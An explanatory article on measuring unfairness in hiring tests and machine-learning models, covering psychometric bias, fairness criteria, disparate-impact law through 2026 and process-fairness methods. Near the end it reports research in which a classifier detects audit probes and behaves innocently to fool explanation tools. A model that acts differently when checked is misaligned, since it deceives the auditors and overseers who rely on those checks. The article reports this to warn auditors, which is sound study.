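# Measuring unfairness in tests and algorithms: content bias, selection-system bias and other faults in how decisions are made

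## What a study of unfairness measures

A test or an algorithm is unfair to a group when a fault in it, or in how people use it, puts members of the group at a disadvantage that its purpose doesn't justify. Measuring unfairness means finding the question, input, label or selection rule at fault and estimating how much harm it does. Psychologists who study educational and employment tests have worked on this since the 1960s. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from past data to make predictions, began to study fairness seriously around 2011. Most of them have instead studied whether a system's decisions or errors are equal across groups. A system with no fault can produce unequal results, and one with several faults can produce equal results if the faults cancel out, so the two kinds of study can lead to different conclusions about the same system.

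Take a company that gives a written test to 100 applicants from group 1 and 100 from group 2, and hires everyone who passes. Sixty people from group 1 pass, and 20 from group 2. Here are some things that could have happened:

- The company calls it a test of natural aptitude, but the score mostly reflects schooling, and the two groups went to different schools.
- A few questions use words that people in group 1 meet more often, so that applicants of equal skill get different marks.
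- Applicants take the test on a computer against the clock, and this understates what people in group 2 can do.
- People in group 2 do better on the job than people in group 1 with the same score.
- The score is accurate as far as it goes, but it covers only part of what makes a good worker, and that part is the one on which group 2 is furthest behind.
- The test has no fault. People in group 2 had fewer chances to learn something the job really requires, and their scores reflect that.

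The pass rates are 60 and 20 percent in every case, but the cases need very different remedies. Throwing out a few badly worded questions does not fix a test that covers only a small part of the job.

### Matching a test to a model

The same list applies to a program that screens job applications, because the parts of a test correspond to the parts of a model. Hutchinson and Mitchell, then researchers at Google, describe this correspondence in their history *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2019). A test question is like a feature, which is one of the inputs to a model, and a person's answer is like the value of that feature for that person. The total score is like the model's output. Tests are usually scored by adding up the points, with or without weights, and this method is itself a simple linear model.

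Suppose a program gives each applicant 2 points per year of experience and 5 for a degree, and takes off 3 for a gap in employment. Someone with four years of experience, a degree and a gap gets 8 + 5 − 3 = 10. A test with one point per right answer works the same way, except that every weight is 1. If women have more employment gaps than men who would do the job equally well, the gap feature works like a test question that women get wrong more often than men of equal ability. The psychologists' definition of bias also applies to trained models. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias (MLMB)* treats it as one sign of bias when a model gives different score levels to groups with the same true level of the trait being measured.

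The analogy is imperfect. A test writer can usually explain what each question is meant to measure, whereas nobody designed an applicant's postcode to measure anything. Many models also combine their inputs in much more complex ways than a weighted sum. And before anyone adds up the points on a test, people have to write the questions and decide how long test takers get and in what room. Cheng (2026), in *Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML*, therefore maps the whole testing process onto machine learning, as a chain of actions and data along which bias can travel. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, a commentary on Cheng's article, considers this more far-reaching than earlier comparisons. The wider scope matters for the hiring test because the badly worded questions and the time limit affected scores before the company made any decision,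 and someone who begins with the decision may never look at them.

### Scores, criteria, groups and decisions

Four variables describe the problem. R is the score that a test or model gives a person. Y is the criterion, the later result that the score should predict, such as job performance, college grades or loan repayment. A is the group, a set of people who share a demographic attribute such as race, sex or first language. D is the decision that someone makes based on the score, here whether to hire or reject the person.

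The choice of A deserves more thought than it usually gets. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of fairness definitions, that people who belong to two groups, such as black women, can face discrimination even if neither group faces it separately. A study that checks race and sex separately can miss this. (The first author is Shira Mitchell, not the Margaret Mitchell of the 2019 history.)

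The standardized gap, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within groups, which measures how widely a group's members spread around their average. If group 1 averages 55 on a test, group 2 averages 45 and the standard deviation is 10, then d = (55 − 45)/10 = 1. With bell-shaped scores, the average member of group 2 then scores below about 84 percent of group 1.

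Validity, r, is the correlation between score and criterion within a group. If r = 0.4, applicants who score one standard deviation above the group's average will on average perform 0.4 standard deviations above the group's average performance. The square of r, here 0.16, is the share of the variation in performance that scores account for. This is realistic for American employment tests, for which Jencks and Phillips (1998), in *The Black-White Test Score Gap*, put the share at 10 to 20 percent, or an r of about 0.32 to 0.45.

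They also report that the gap between black and white job applicants has traditionally been about one standard deviation on tests, but about 0.4 in job performance where employers don't screen. Both numbers can be right if people with equal scores perform equally well on average, whatever their group. A score gap of d then leads to a performance gap of r × d, where r is the correlation between scores and performance. With d = 1 and r = 0.4, the performance gap is 0.4. A weak predictor can therefore show a large gap between groups whose job performance differs much less, without overpredicting or underpredicting either group's average performance.

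### Three outcome-based criteria

An outcome-based fairness criterion requires a selection rate, an error rate or a success rate to be equal across groups. Suppose the company with the hiring test takes on all 200 applicants for a trial period, whatever their test results, and learns who does the job well. Each applicant then falls into one of the four boxes of a confusion matrix, depending on whether they passed the test and whether they do the job well.

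| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, does the job well (true positive) | 48 | 16 |
| Passed, does it badly (false positive) | 12 | 4 |
| Failed, does the job well (false negative) | 12 | 24 |
| Failed, does it badly (true negative) | 28 | 56 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

In group 1, 60 people do the job well, compared with 40 in group 2. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the example's figures correspond to gaps of about 1.1 standard deviations on the test and 0.5 on the job, which are fairly close to the American figures.

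Machine-learning researchers sort most of their fairness criteria into three groups. In the table, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and | means "given".

| Criterion | Formula | Rate that must be equal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | D ⊥ A | Share of applicants who pass | 60/100 = 60% | 20/100 = 20% | No |
| Separation | D ⊥ A \| Y | Share of good workers who pass (true positive rate) | 48/60 = 80% | 16/40 = 40% | No |
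| | | Share of poor workers who pass (false positive rate) | 12/40 = 30% | 4/60 = 7% | No |
| Sufficiency | Y ⊥ A \| D | Share of those who pass who are good workers | 48/60 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% | Yes |
| | | Share of those who fail who are good workers | 12/40 = 30% | 24/80 = 30% | Yes |

So the test is fair by one criterion and unfair by two. All three criteria also apply to the score, with R in place of D.

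Writers use the names of these criteria inconsistently, so it is safer to go by the formula. Independence is often called "demographic parity". Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call separation "equalized odds". They also define a weaker rule, "equal opportunity", which requires only equal true positive rates, so good workers must have the same chance of a job whichever group they come from. In the example those chances are 80 and 40 percent. Writers sometimes mistakenly use "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates. Even Hutchinson and Mitchell call equalized odds "sufficiency" in one line, although the formula next to it and a later table in the same paper both define it as separation.

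The company could not satisfy everyone by adjusting the pass mark or the test. Suppose it gave group 2 the same true and false positive rates as group 1. It would then hire 32 of the 40 good workers (80 percent) and 18 of the 60 poor ones (30 percent). Separation would hold, but only 32 of the 50 people hired from group 2, or 64 percent, would do the job well, against 80 percent in group 1, so sufficiency would fail. Independence would still fail too, because the company would hire 60 percent of group 1 and 50 percent of group 2. Mitchell and colleagues explain that separation and sufficiency can both hold only if the groups have equal success rates or the prediction is perfect, apart from unusual cases in which some group never has one of the outcomes.

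This arithmetic lay behind a dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants whom the police did not re-arrest, black defendants were twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that among defendants rated high-risk, about the same proportion of each racial group was later re-arrested. Both sets of figures were correct, but ProPublica was checking part of separation and Northpointe part of sufficiency.

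Employers can rarely run a trial period like the one in the example, so they usually don't see how the people they turned away would have done. Lenders don't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, and it leaves half of the confusion matrix blank. The half that an employer can fill in may also be wrong if Y is a supervisor's rating and the supervisor rates one group too harshly.

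Even if every number in the matrix is known and correct, the numbers don't show which of the six explanations for the hiring test is true. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They call their criteria "oblivious" because the criteria depend only on the joint statistics of score or decision, criterion and group, and not on the features or how the predictor was built. They prove that two situations with different causes, which people might well judge differently, can produce statistics that no oblivious test can tell apart. They defend the criteria on the practical grounds that outsiders often have only the scores, and that anyone who goes further must make causal assumptions or subjective judgments about particular features. Having to make them is a real drawback, but a study of unfairness must do so at some point.

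### From unfair tests to fair use, 1964 to 1976

Psychologists had worked out most of these criteria first. Hutchinson and Mitchell begin their history with the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed racial discrimination in employment and in universities that take federal money. Tests for jobs and college places immediately came under suspicion, and researchers responded by asking how a test could be unfair.

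T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias in 1966. She called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for members of a group. She compared scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, with later grades at three colleges. She identified black students through an admissions office, a list from the civil rights organization NAACP, and class photographs. She found little evidence of bias. Two years later, she and Thomas Hilton tested whether race and social class made more difference on some test questions than on others.

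Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that researchers should study whether scores are used fairly instead of judging the scores themselves. Over the next five years, he and others proposed about a dozen definitions of fairness. Nancy Cole's 1973 definition is identical to equal opportunity, as defined in 2016. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick defined the equivalents of separation and sufficiency in 1976. Richard Darlington had also documented the conflict behind the COMPAS dispute, showing in 1971 that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups do not differ on the outcome being predicted.

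In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to fairness formulas, and research on them largely stopped afterwards. The formulas contradicted each other, and several of their creators concluded that the choice among them depended on values, which statistics could not supply. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began to rank each job seeker only against others of the same ethnic group, a practice called race-norming. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned it after years of argument.

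Work on single questions continued, however. In 1979 Janice Scheuneman gave the definition behind what psychologists now call differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. Test makers still check for DIF, probably in part because it is convenient. They can match people on their total scores using answers already on file, without waiting several years for college grades. But in 2001 Cole and Michael Zieky wrote that nobody had found a statistic that could establish whether a question or a test is fair.

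### What Hutchinson and Mitchell proposed

Hutchinson and Mitchell feared that machine learning would repeat the second half of this story, and suggested going back to the first. They proposed that researchers quantify different kinds of unfairness, such as content bias and selection-system bias, and shift their attention from outcomes to inputs and processes, including processes at work well before anyone makes a decision. They argued in part that people seek justice when they believe something has been unfair, though others can dispute this.

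They also sketched one such measurement, modeled on DIF. It compares the distribution of each model feature X across groups among people who received the same score r, written P(X | R = r, A = a). Suppose a bank's model gives a set of applicants the same 90 percent chance of repaying a loan, and that within this set the average income is $50,000 in group 1 and $60,000 in group 2. On average, people in group 2 needed $10,000 more income to get the same prediction. This difference doesn't prove a fault, since they may have had larger debts, which the bank has good reason to count. Unlike an overall approval rate, though, it gives an investigator a reason to look for whatever in the model offset the extra income.

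The proposal is a few paragraphs in a work of history, and its two authors made none of the measurements they recommended. In 2019 they knew of no machine-learning counterpart to DIF. Some now exist, such as *FairTree* (2026), which audits models by adapting a technique psychologists use to find the subgroups in which questions work differently. Such methods locate disparities. Suk separates finding that a disparity exists from understanding why, and puts DIF in the first category along with equalized odds. An investigator who also wants the reason needs assumptions about causes, and has to decide which causes are legitimate.

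### Jencks's five kinds of bias

Hutchinson and Mitchell pointed to the sociologist Christopher Jencks, who distinguished five possible kinds of racial bias in testing. These are the first five explanations for the hiring test, in the same order.

Jencks thought two of the five biases were serious and three were probably minor, according to Jencks and Phillips's summary of his chapter. The serious ones were labeling bias and selection-system bias. He considered labeling bias serious because people take "intelligence" and "aptitude" to mean something inborn, when the tests measure abilities that people have developed. Content bias looked small, because removing the words with unusually large differences between black and white test takers from a standard vocabulary test hardly shrinks the overall gap. The tester's race made little difference to black and white test takers' relative standing,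 although there was some evidence that how a tester describes the test can matter. Black students and workers tended to perform slightly worse than white ones with the same scores, so the tests did not underpredict their performance.

These conclusions are about black and white Americans and the standardized tests of the late twentieth century. They don't indicate what an investigator will find in a résumé-screening program or in a comparison of native and non-native speakers, where content bias could easily be the main problem. The five questions still apply in those cases, and each requires different data.

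| Kind of bias | Question | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling bias | Does the score measure what its name claims, or something else on which the group is worse off? | What the makers claim and what users take the score to mean; evidence of what raises and lowers scores in each group; if possible, a separate measure of the trait in the name |
| Content bias | Do particular questions or inputs favor one group over another of equal ability? | Each person's answer to each question, or value on each input; group; a measure of ability on which to match people, often the total score |
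| Methodological bias | Does the way of assessing an ability understate one group's competence? | Scores from comparable people in each group under different conditions, such as another tester, format or time limit, ideally with people assigned to conditions at random |
| Prediction bias | Do people with equal scores from different groups go on to do systematically better or worse? | Score, group and later performance for the same people, and a record of how they were selected |
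| Selection-system bias | Does the procedure admit fewer of a group than selection on actual performance would? | The gap d on the score and on the criterion, and the share of applicants selected; ideally, the performance of people whom nobody screened |

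## Deciding whether to start from unfairness or from equal outcomes

An employer can usually compare two groups' pass rates from records it already has. Answering any of Jencks's five questions takes more than that, sometimes years of performance data, so anyone planning a study needs a reason to do the extra work. The case for starting from unfairness rests on three claims: people complain of particular wrongs, an organization can fix a fault once someone has identified it, and decades of research on fairness criteria settled very little. Each claim has some merit but is weaker than it looks.

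### What people complain about

Hutchinson and Mitchell gave no evidence for their remark that people seek justice when they believe something has been unfair, but workplace psychologists have collected some. They call the fairness of outcomes such as pay "distributive justice". Procedural justice concerns how managers reach a decision, including whether they are consistent and use accurate information. Interactional justice concerns how managers explain decisions and whether they treat people with respect.

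Cojuharenco and Patient (2013), in *Workplace fairness versus unfairness*, ran three studies of which kinds of justice come to mind when people think about fairness and unfairness. In the first, people described fair or unfair events they remembered. The unfair events touched on more kinds of justice at once and were more likely to involve interactional justice, while the fair ones were more likely to involve outcomes. In the second, participants asked fewer questions about interpersonal treatment when assessing an event's fairness than when assessing its unfairness. The third, an experiment with written scenarios, traced the difference to how people picture work, which they do in rather abstract terms when thinking about fairness and in concrete detail when thinking about unfairness.

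This doesn't show that people care about process more than results, because a manager's rudeness is not a faulty input. In a related study, one employee complained of learning about a demotion from the company's website. Checking test questions or model features would not reveal such treatment.

The related study, *Seeing the "forest" or the "trees" of organizational justice* (Cojuharenco, Patient and Bashshur, 2011), surveyed 494 full-time American employees and asked each to describe an unfair event at work that concerned them. The researchers classed 47 percent of the 335 descriptions they received as mainly about outcomes, 34 percent as mainly about procedures and 19 percent as mainly about interpersonal treatment. This is compatible with the 2013 result, which compared unfair events with fair ones. People mention interpersonal treatment more when they think about unfairness than when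 they think about fairness, but they still mention outcomes most.

The 47 percent figure is also not evidence that employees want equal results across groups. One event coded under "outcomes" involved a short-term worker who was always on the internet but earned more per hour than the person complaining. This complaint compares two people, so equal average pay for men and women would not resolve it. The coders put an event described only as "gender discrimination" under procedures rather than outcomes.

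Timing also affects what people mention. In another experiment, Cojuharenco and colleagues had some people recall an unfair event and others imagine a future one. Outcomes were more prominent among those looking ahead, and interpersonal treatment among those looking back. A company that surveys applicants before and after a test may well collect different complaints each time.

In *Adding the “In” to Justice* (2015), Colquitt, Long and colleagues tested the broader assumption that injustice affects people more than justice does. They interviewed 50 executive MBA students twice, a month apart, once about supervisors who follow the rules of fair treatment and once about supervisors who break them. Hostility came up 62 times in the interviews about broken rules and never in the others. Distraction from work came up 155 times in the interviews about broken rules and 6 times in the others. But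 self-esteem came up more often in the interviews about supervisors who follow the rules, 45 times compared with 14.

The researchers then surveyed 143 employees and their supervisors over about two months. Rule-breaking predicted hostility, distraction and counterproductive behavior even after controlling for rule-following, with standardized coefficients between 0.36 and 0.40. Only rule-following detectably predicted job performance and voluntary help beyond the job (0.26 for both). The researchers concluded that injustice often doesn't matter more than justice.

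The usual questionnaires measure only how far a supervisor follows the rules. When Colquitt and colleagues added questions about breaking them, their model explained 35 percent of the variation in hostility, up from 29 percent. This is a good reason to ask people directly about unfair treatment. But the interviews give no reason to examine inputs before outcomes, because the pattern was much the same for outcomes, procedures and interpersonal treatment. An employee can also experience an unequal outcome as a broken rule.

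### A fault that someone can repair

The argument from repair is stronger. Suppose an investigator finds that three of the hiring test's 50 questions use sailing terms unrelated to the job. The company drops them and adjusts the pass mark in proportion. Five more people from group 2 pass, and nobody's result changes in group 1. The pass rates are now 60 and 25 percent, so the company knows that the three questions produced 5 points of the original 40-point gap.

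The company learns much less from a failed parity test. It knows that 60 is more than 20, which fits all six explanations. It could equalize the rates by lowering the pass mark for group 2, but the sailing questions would still be in the test, and people in group 2 would still get lower scores than equally skilled people in group 1. If the groups are racial, the lower pass mark would be illegal in the United States, because the law that banned race-norming also bans separate pass marks by race or sex.

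However, 35 points of the gap remain. An investigator who finds one fault and stops may leave everyone thinking the problem is solved, but the easiest faults to name are not necessarily the most harmful. Jencks thought content bias was probably a minor matter in the tests he examined, and an editor can fix it by deleting questions. The faults he considered serious are harder to repair. An employer that relies on a narrow test may have to find or invent a broader one, and it still has jobs to fill in the meantime.

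### What thirty years of criteria settled

The third claim relies on people who had worked in the field. Cole, who had proposed one of the criteria, looked back on the field with Zieky in *The New Faces of Fairness* (2001). Hutchinson and Mitchell quote the paper's conclusion that about 30 years of research had "not supplied any analyses to unequivocally indicate fairness or unfairness". Cole and Zieky added that the research had produced no clear procedures for avoiding unfairness, and that professional and public views of fairness were often at odds.

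Cole and Zieky's verdict is damaging to fairness formulas, but it applies just as much to the alternative, because they said "fairness or unfairness" and included statistics for single questions. Anyone who cites them against parity criteria has to accept the same conclusion about DIF. DIF's advantage was that a test maker could act on it without settling what fairness is. A reviewer can look at a flagged question and either find the fault and remove the question, or decide that nothing is wrong with it.

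Some psychologists in the 1970s had instead proposed stating values openly and including them in the calculation. Richard Darlington suggested adjusting the criterion by an amount k for membership in a group, where k represents how much the institution values admitting that group's members, and then choosing the test that best predicts the adjusted criterion. With k = 0, only performance counts. Petersen and Novick wanted institutions to maximize expected utility by assigning a value to each possible result, such as hiring a good worker or turning one away, and choosing the policy with the highest average value. Institutions must still decide which values to use, but both methods make those values harder to hide.

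### Objections to starting from unfairness

The two starting points are less separate than they appear in the debate. Calling a test biased requires some idea of what an unbiased test would do. The hiring test, for example, is unbiased if the standard is sufficiency but biased if it is separation. Two of Jencks's five kinds of bias, prediction bias and selection-system bias, are also comparisons of results between groups.

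Defenders can reply that people find it easier to agree about one test question than about a whole hiring system. Most would accept that applicants of equal skill should have the same chance of getting a question right, but far fewer agree on what share of the jobs each group should get. This seems correct, but someone still has to decide what the skill is and whether it includes knowing sailing terms, as it might for a job at a marina.

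Another objection is that nobody would have started looking for faults without unequal outcomes. The company examined its questions because the gap between 60 and 20 percent looked wrong. Most investigations begin this way, which is a good reason to keep collecting data on outcomes. But equal outcomes don't justify ending the search, because faults can cancel each other out.

The hardest objection to answer is that a faultless procedure can still pass on disadvantages that people bring to it. In 1964 an examiner for the Fair Employment Practices Commission in Illinois found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a black applicant. The examiner said the company's five-minute screening test did not account for inequalities and the environment of "culturally deprived" groups. The Illinois Supreme Court later found that Myart had passed the test and declined to rule on whether it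 was fair, so it never decided whether an employer must answer for inequalities that it did not create.

Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021) take the objection further in *Beyond "Fairness"*, arguing that educational AI can reproduce structural injustice, the disadvantage that institutions and social systems create together, even when it performs equally well for different groups. Researchers have checked, for example, whether software that detects confusion, frustration and boredom is equally accurate for urban and rural students. Even if it is, a parent could still ask why a school should monitor children for boredom at all. Many of these researchers assume that the technology is generally beneficial and only needs to benefit everyone equally, an assumption that Madaio and colleagues see good reason to doubt.

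Madaio and colleagues mainly criticize parity, but they make a similar complaint about the psychologists' studies of unfairness, which checked whether questions were equally difficult for students of equal ability but set aside how "ability" was defined. They also ask whom a test might harm even when it works correctly. A DIF study can't show this because it takes ability as given.

A study of unfairness can at least show where the disadvantage did not come from. If the hiring test is accurate and group 2 had worse schools, rewriting the questions won't help, but paid training before the test might. However, a report that finds no fault in the test gives an unwilling employer an excuse to do nothing. The investigator should state the study's assumptions, including its definition of good work, and should not write "fair" where the evidence supports only "we found no fault in these questions".

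### The four-fifths rule

Employers in the United States have long used a test that starts from outcomes, called the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Federal agencies generally regard a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for that group.

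For the hiring test, the ratio of selection rates is 0.20/0.60, or 0.33. Group 2 would need 48 passes instead of 20 to reach four-fifths of 60. The four-fifths rule is a loose version of independence that allows selection rates to differ somewhat.

It can mislead in several ways:

- With small numbers it reacts to chance. If 3 of 5 people pass from one group and 2 of 5 from another, the ratio is 0.67, and one person made the difference.
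- With large numbers it can miss a gap that is clearly not chance. If 500 of 1,000 pass from one group and 410 of 1,000 from another, the ratio is 0.82. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times.
- It depends on counting passes and not failures. Pass rates of 95 and 80 percent give a ratio of 0.84, although one group fails four times as often as the other.

The guidelines address the first two problems. Agencies can treat a smaller difference as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and can disregard a larger one if it is based on very few people. An investigator should therefore report the ratio along with the raw counts and a significance test.

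A ratio below 0.8 matters because of disparate impact, the legal doctrine that an employer can be liable for a practice that harms one group disproportionately, even if nobody intended the harm. The Supreme Court recognized the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. A low ratio is not in itself illegal. A person who sues must normally show that a particular practice causes the disparity, and the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if that defense succeeds, the person suing can win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

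So an American lawsuit of this kind begins with an outcome and moves on to a fault. *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) shows why both steps matter. Connecticut gave a written test to employees who wanted to become permanent supervisors. 26 of the 48 black candidates passed (54 percent), compared with 206 of the 259 white candidates (80 percent), a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 11 of the 48 black candidates (23 percent) and 35 of the 259 white ones (14 percent), so the final results showed no disadvantage to black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the black candidates who had failed the test could still challenge it, because favorable treatment of other black candidates at a later stage did not help them.

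### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has now largely turned against this way of using outcomes. In an executive order of April 2025, the president told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, concluded that the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them. It reached the same conclusion about the Uniform Guidelines. In its announcement, the Justice Department said the EEOC's guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be held liable for unequal results whatever their likely intent.

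The opinion would change much more than the four-fifths rule. Mondaq says an employer's aptitude tests and background checks would be presumed job-related, and the employer could be liable only for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness". A challenger who showed only that a test was poorly related to the job would lose. Former leaders of the agency have replied that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they also object that the opinion relies on Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which no other justice joined.

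In *Ricci*, the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than black ones. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Besides the large gap in results, the city would have needed evidence that the exam was not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative. An employer that wants to drop a test because of a gap in results therefore has a practical reason to look for a fault in the test first.

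The opinion leaves Title VII's disparate-impact provisions in place, and people can still sue under them. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* notes that the opinion is not binding, though it shows how the government intends to act. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) says that liability will survive even if the guidelines disappear.

The guidelines may soon be rescinded. By October 2026, the EEOC had sent its proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission's agenda, as summarized by the National Law Review, projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Even on that timetable, the four-fifths rule remains in federal regulations at the end of 2026. The EEOC has said that its action would not affect how other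 agencies interpret and apply the guidelines, but the federal personnel office removed them from its own hiring regulations on July 31.

The commission has since shifted its enforcement attention from disparate impact to intentional discrimination, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record, according to Colvin (2026) in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. Employment experts still advise companies to continue their adverse-impact analyses and validation studies, and Maurer (2026) calls the current position a gray area in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*.

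In July 2026 the EEOC also proposed to stop requiring the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers and other organizations give the makeup of their workforce. These reports show officials where a group is scarce, though they don't include pass rates for tests. If the proposal goes through, investigators outside a company will have fewer signs of where to look for faults, and will depend more on complaints and on what the company chooses to disclose.

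### Process fairness in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers took up procedural justice a few years before Hutchinson and Mitchell wrote, though only on a small scale. At first they asked people which features a model should be allowed to use. Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), defined a model's process fairness as the share of people who consider all its features fair to use. Suppose 9 people in 10 accept a defendant's own criminal record as a feature, 8 accept employment history and 5 accept the records of the defendant's friends. A model that uses all three can score at most 50 percent. Dropping the friends' records raises the maximum to 80 percent but may make predictions worse.

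They applied this measure to two sets of criminal justice data. They could make the process fairer with little loss of fairness in outcomes, but with some loss of accuracy. They also let respondents reconsider a feature after learning that it would make predictions more accurate or widen the disparity between groups, since knowing this might change their judgment.

In a companion paper, *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 576 people about why they object to particular features. They identified eight considerations, including whether a feature is relevant, whether it is reliable and whether the person had a choice about it. They could predict with more than 85 percent accuracy whether someone would call a feature fair from that person's answers on these considerations. People disagreed considerably, however. A survey of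 this kind is a useful measure of opinion about inputs, but a majority can approve of a feature that works against one group. For example, most people might accept gaps in employment as relevant to hiring without thinking about who has them.

*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), by Ziming Wang, Changwu Huang and Xin Yao, examines whether a model uses its features in the same way for two groups. The method matches similar people from each group and uses feature attribution to estimate how much each feature contributed to each person's prediction. It then tests whether the contributions follow the same distribution in both groups. If they don't, it identifies the features responsible, so that a developer can remove them or reduce their influence. This comes closer to identifying a fault than the surveys did. It would not catch everything that the surveys catch, because a model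 that counts friends' criminal records in the same way for everyone could pass.

Wang and colleagues followed this with *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), which trained models on one artificial dataset and six real ones. Optimizing for a fair process reduced the bias that the model itself introduced or amplified, and it also made outcomes more equal. When the models were optimized for equal outcomes, they learned to favor the disadvantaged group, which offset the advantage that the data gave the other group. Both bias in the data and the model's process affected outcomes. These experiments illustrate the objection about inherited disadvantage, that a model can treat similar people alike and still pass on what was wrong with its data. Cheng's 2026 framework extends the search for unfairness to the steps that produce the data.

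Process checks can also make a bad system look acceptable. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues deceived two popular feature-attribution tools with a model that classified defendants by race alone. The tools work by feeding a model many slightly altered inputs and measuring how its predictions change, so the researchers programmed their model to switch to a harmless rule whenever an input looked artificial. The tools then often reported an irrelevant feature as the main reason for the predictions. An auditor who relied on them could have certified a racist model, but comparing its decisions for real black and white defendants would have revealed the problem.

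A dishonest company can also manipulate outcomes. It could hire the best applicants from group 1 and pick applicants from group 2 at random until the hiring rates match. The four-fifths ratio would be 1, but the new employees from group 2 would do worse on average than those the company could have chosen with its own test. Either kind of check is more trustworthy if someone outside the company chooses the data and does the analysis.

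### When to start from each

The choice depends mainly on what an investigator can see and what someone can do with the answer. Comparing outcomes is the better start for an outsider who has only the decisions, or for a regulator who must pick a few systems to examine out of hundreds. It is also better when the criterion, such as supervisors' ratings, may be prejudiced, because a check that relies on it can hide the fault. In some cases, equal outcomes are themselves the goal. If one neighborhood waits three hours to vote and another waits ten minutes, no measure of merit could justify the difference, and officials should shorten the wait even before anyone has explained it.

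Starting from a suspected fault works better for someone who has the individual answers or inputs and can change the system. Whether or not the overall rates differ, it is the right response to a specific complaint, such as an applicant's report that the screening software timed out on an older computer. It is also the only option when the rates are equal but there is reason to think faults cancel each other out, as they could have in *Teal*.

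An employer with full records should examine both outcomes and faults in the process, starting with outcomes because they take less work to check. It should calculate each group's selection rate at every step, not just the final decision, then look for faults where the gaps are widest and wherever people have complained. After fixing a fault, it should compare the rates again. If a wide gap remains and nobody can find a fault, the employer still has to ask whether the test measures what the job requires.

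## Checking what a score claims to measure and how it is collected

Investigators usually search for unfair questions by comparing people with the same total score, which assumes that the total score is sound. Two of Jencks's five kinds of bias can distort the whole score: labeling bias, which concerns what people take the score to mean, and methodological bias, which concerns how a tester or a program obtains it. An investigator should look for both before examining single questions.

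### Intelligence tests and their name

Jencks's main example of labeling bias was the intelligence test, which measures developed skill but which many people read as a measure of inborn potential. An employer who learns that one group scores lower on an "aptitude" test may conclude that its members were born with less ability, though the test can't show this. According to Jencks and Phillips, even psychologists who believe the gap between black and white Americans is partly innate accept that the tests overstate the gap that would remain if both groups grew up in identical surroundings.

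Old test results show how much surroundings affect test scores. The average white American who took the Stanford-Binet, an IQ test, in 1978 scored higher than 82 percent of the white Americans who took it in 1932. If scores follow a bell curve, the average rose by about 0.9 standard deviations in 46 years, which is too fast for genetic change to explain. The rise is almost as large as the gap in average scores between black and white job applicants.

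Jencks's remedy was a new label, because no change to the questions can turn a test of developed skill into a test of innate potential. The company with the hiring test could call it a test of reasoning skills instead of natural aptitude. The same 60 and 20 people would pass, but the new label should change how managers treat those who fail, since people can go on learning a skill. An investigator can check this by asking managers, before and after the renaming, what they conclude about an applicant from a low score.

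When a decision depends on a quality that the score doesn't actually measure, the decision-maker needs a different measure, not just a more accurate label. If a hospital wants to help its sickest patients but its score measures something else, renaming the score will still leave the wrong patients in the program.

### Four steps for finding labeling bias

1. Write down the quality that people believe the score measures, in the words of whoever makes or uses it.
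2. Write down what the data record. For a test, this means the tasks people did. For a model, it means the exact label, which is the result that developers trained it to predict.
3. List the reasons why the quality and the record might differ more for one group than for another.
4. Find an independent measure of the quality, and compare the groups on it at equal scores.

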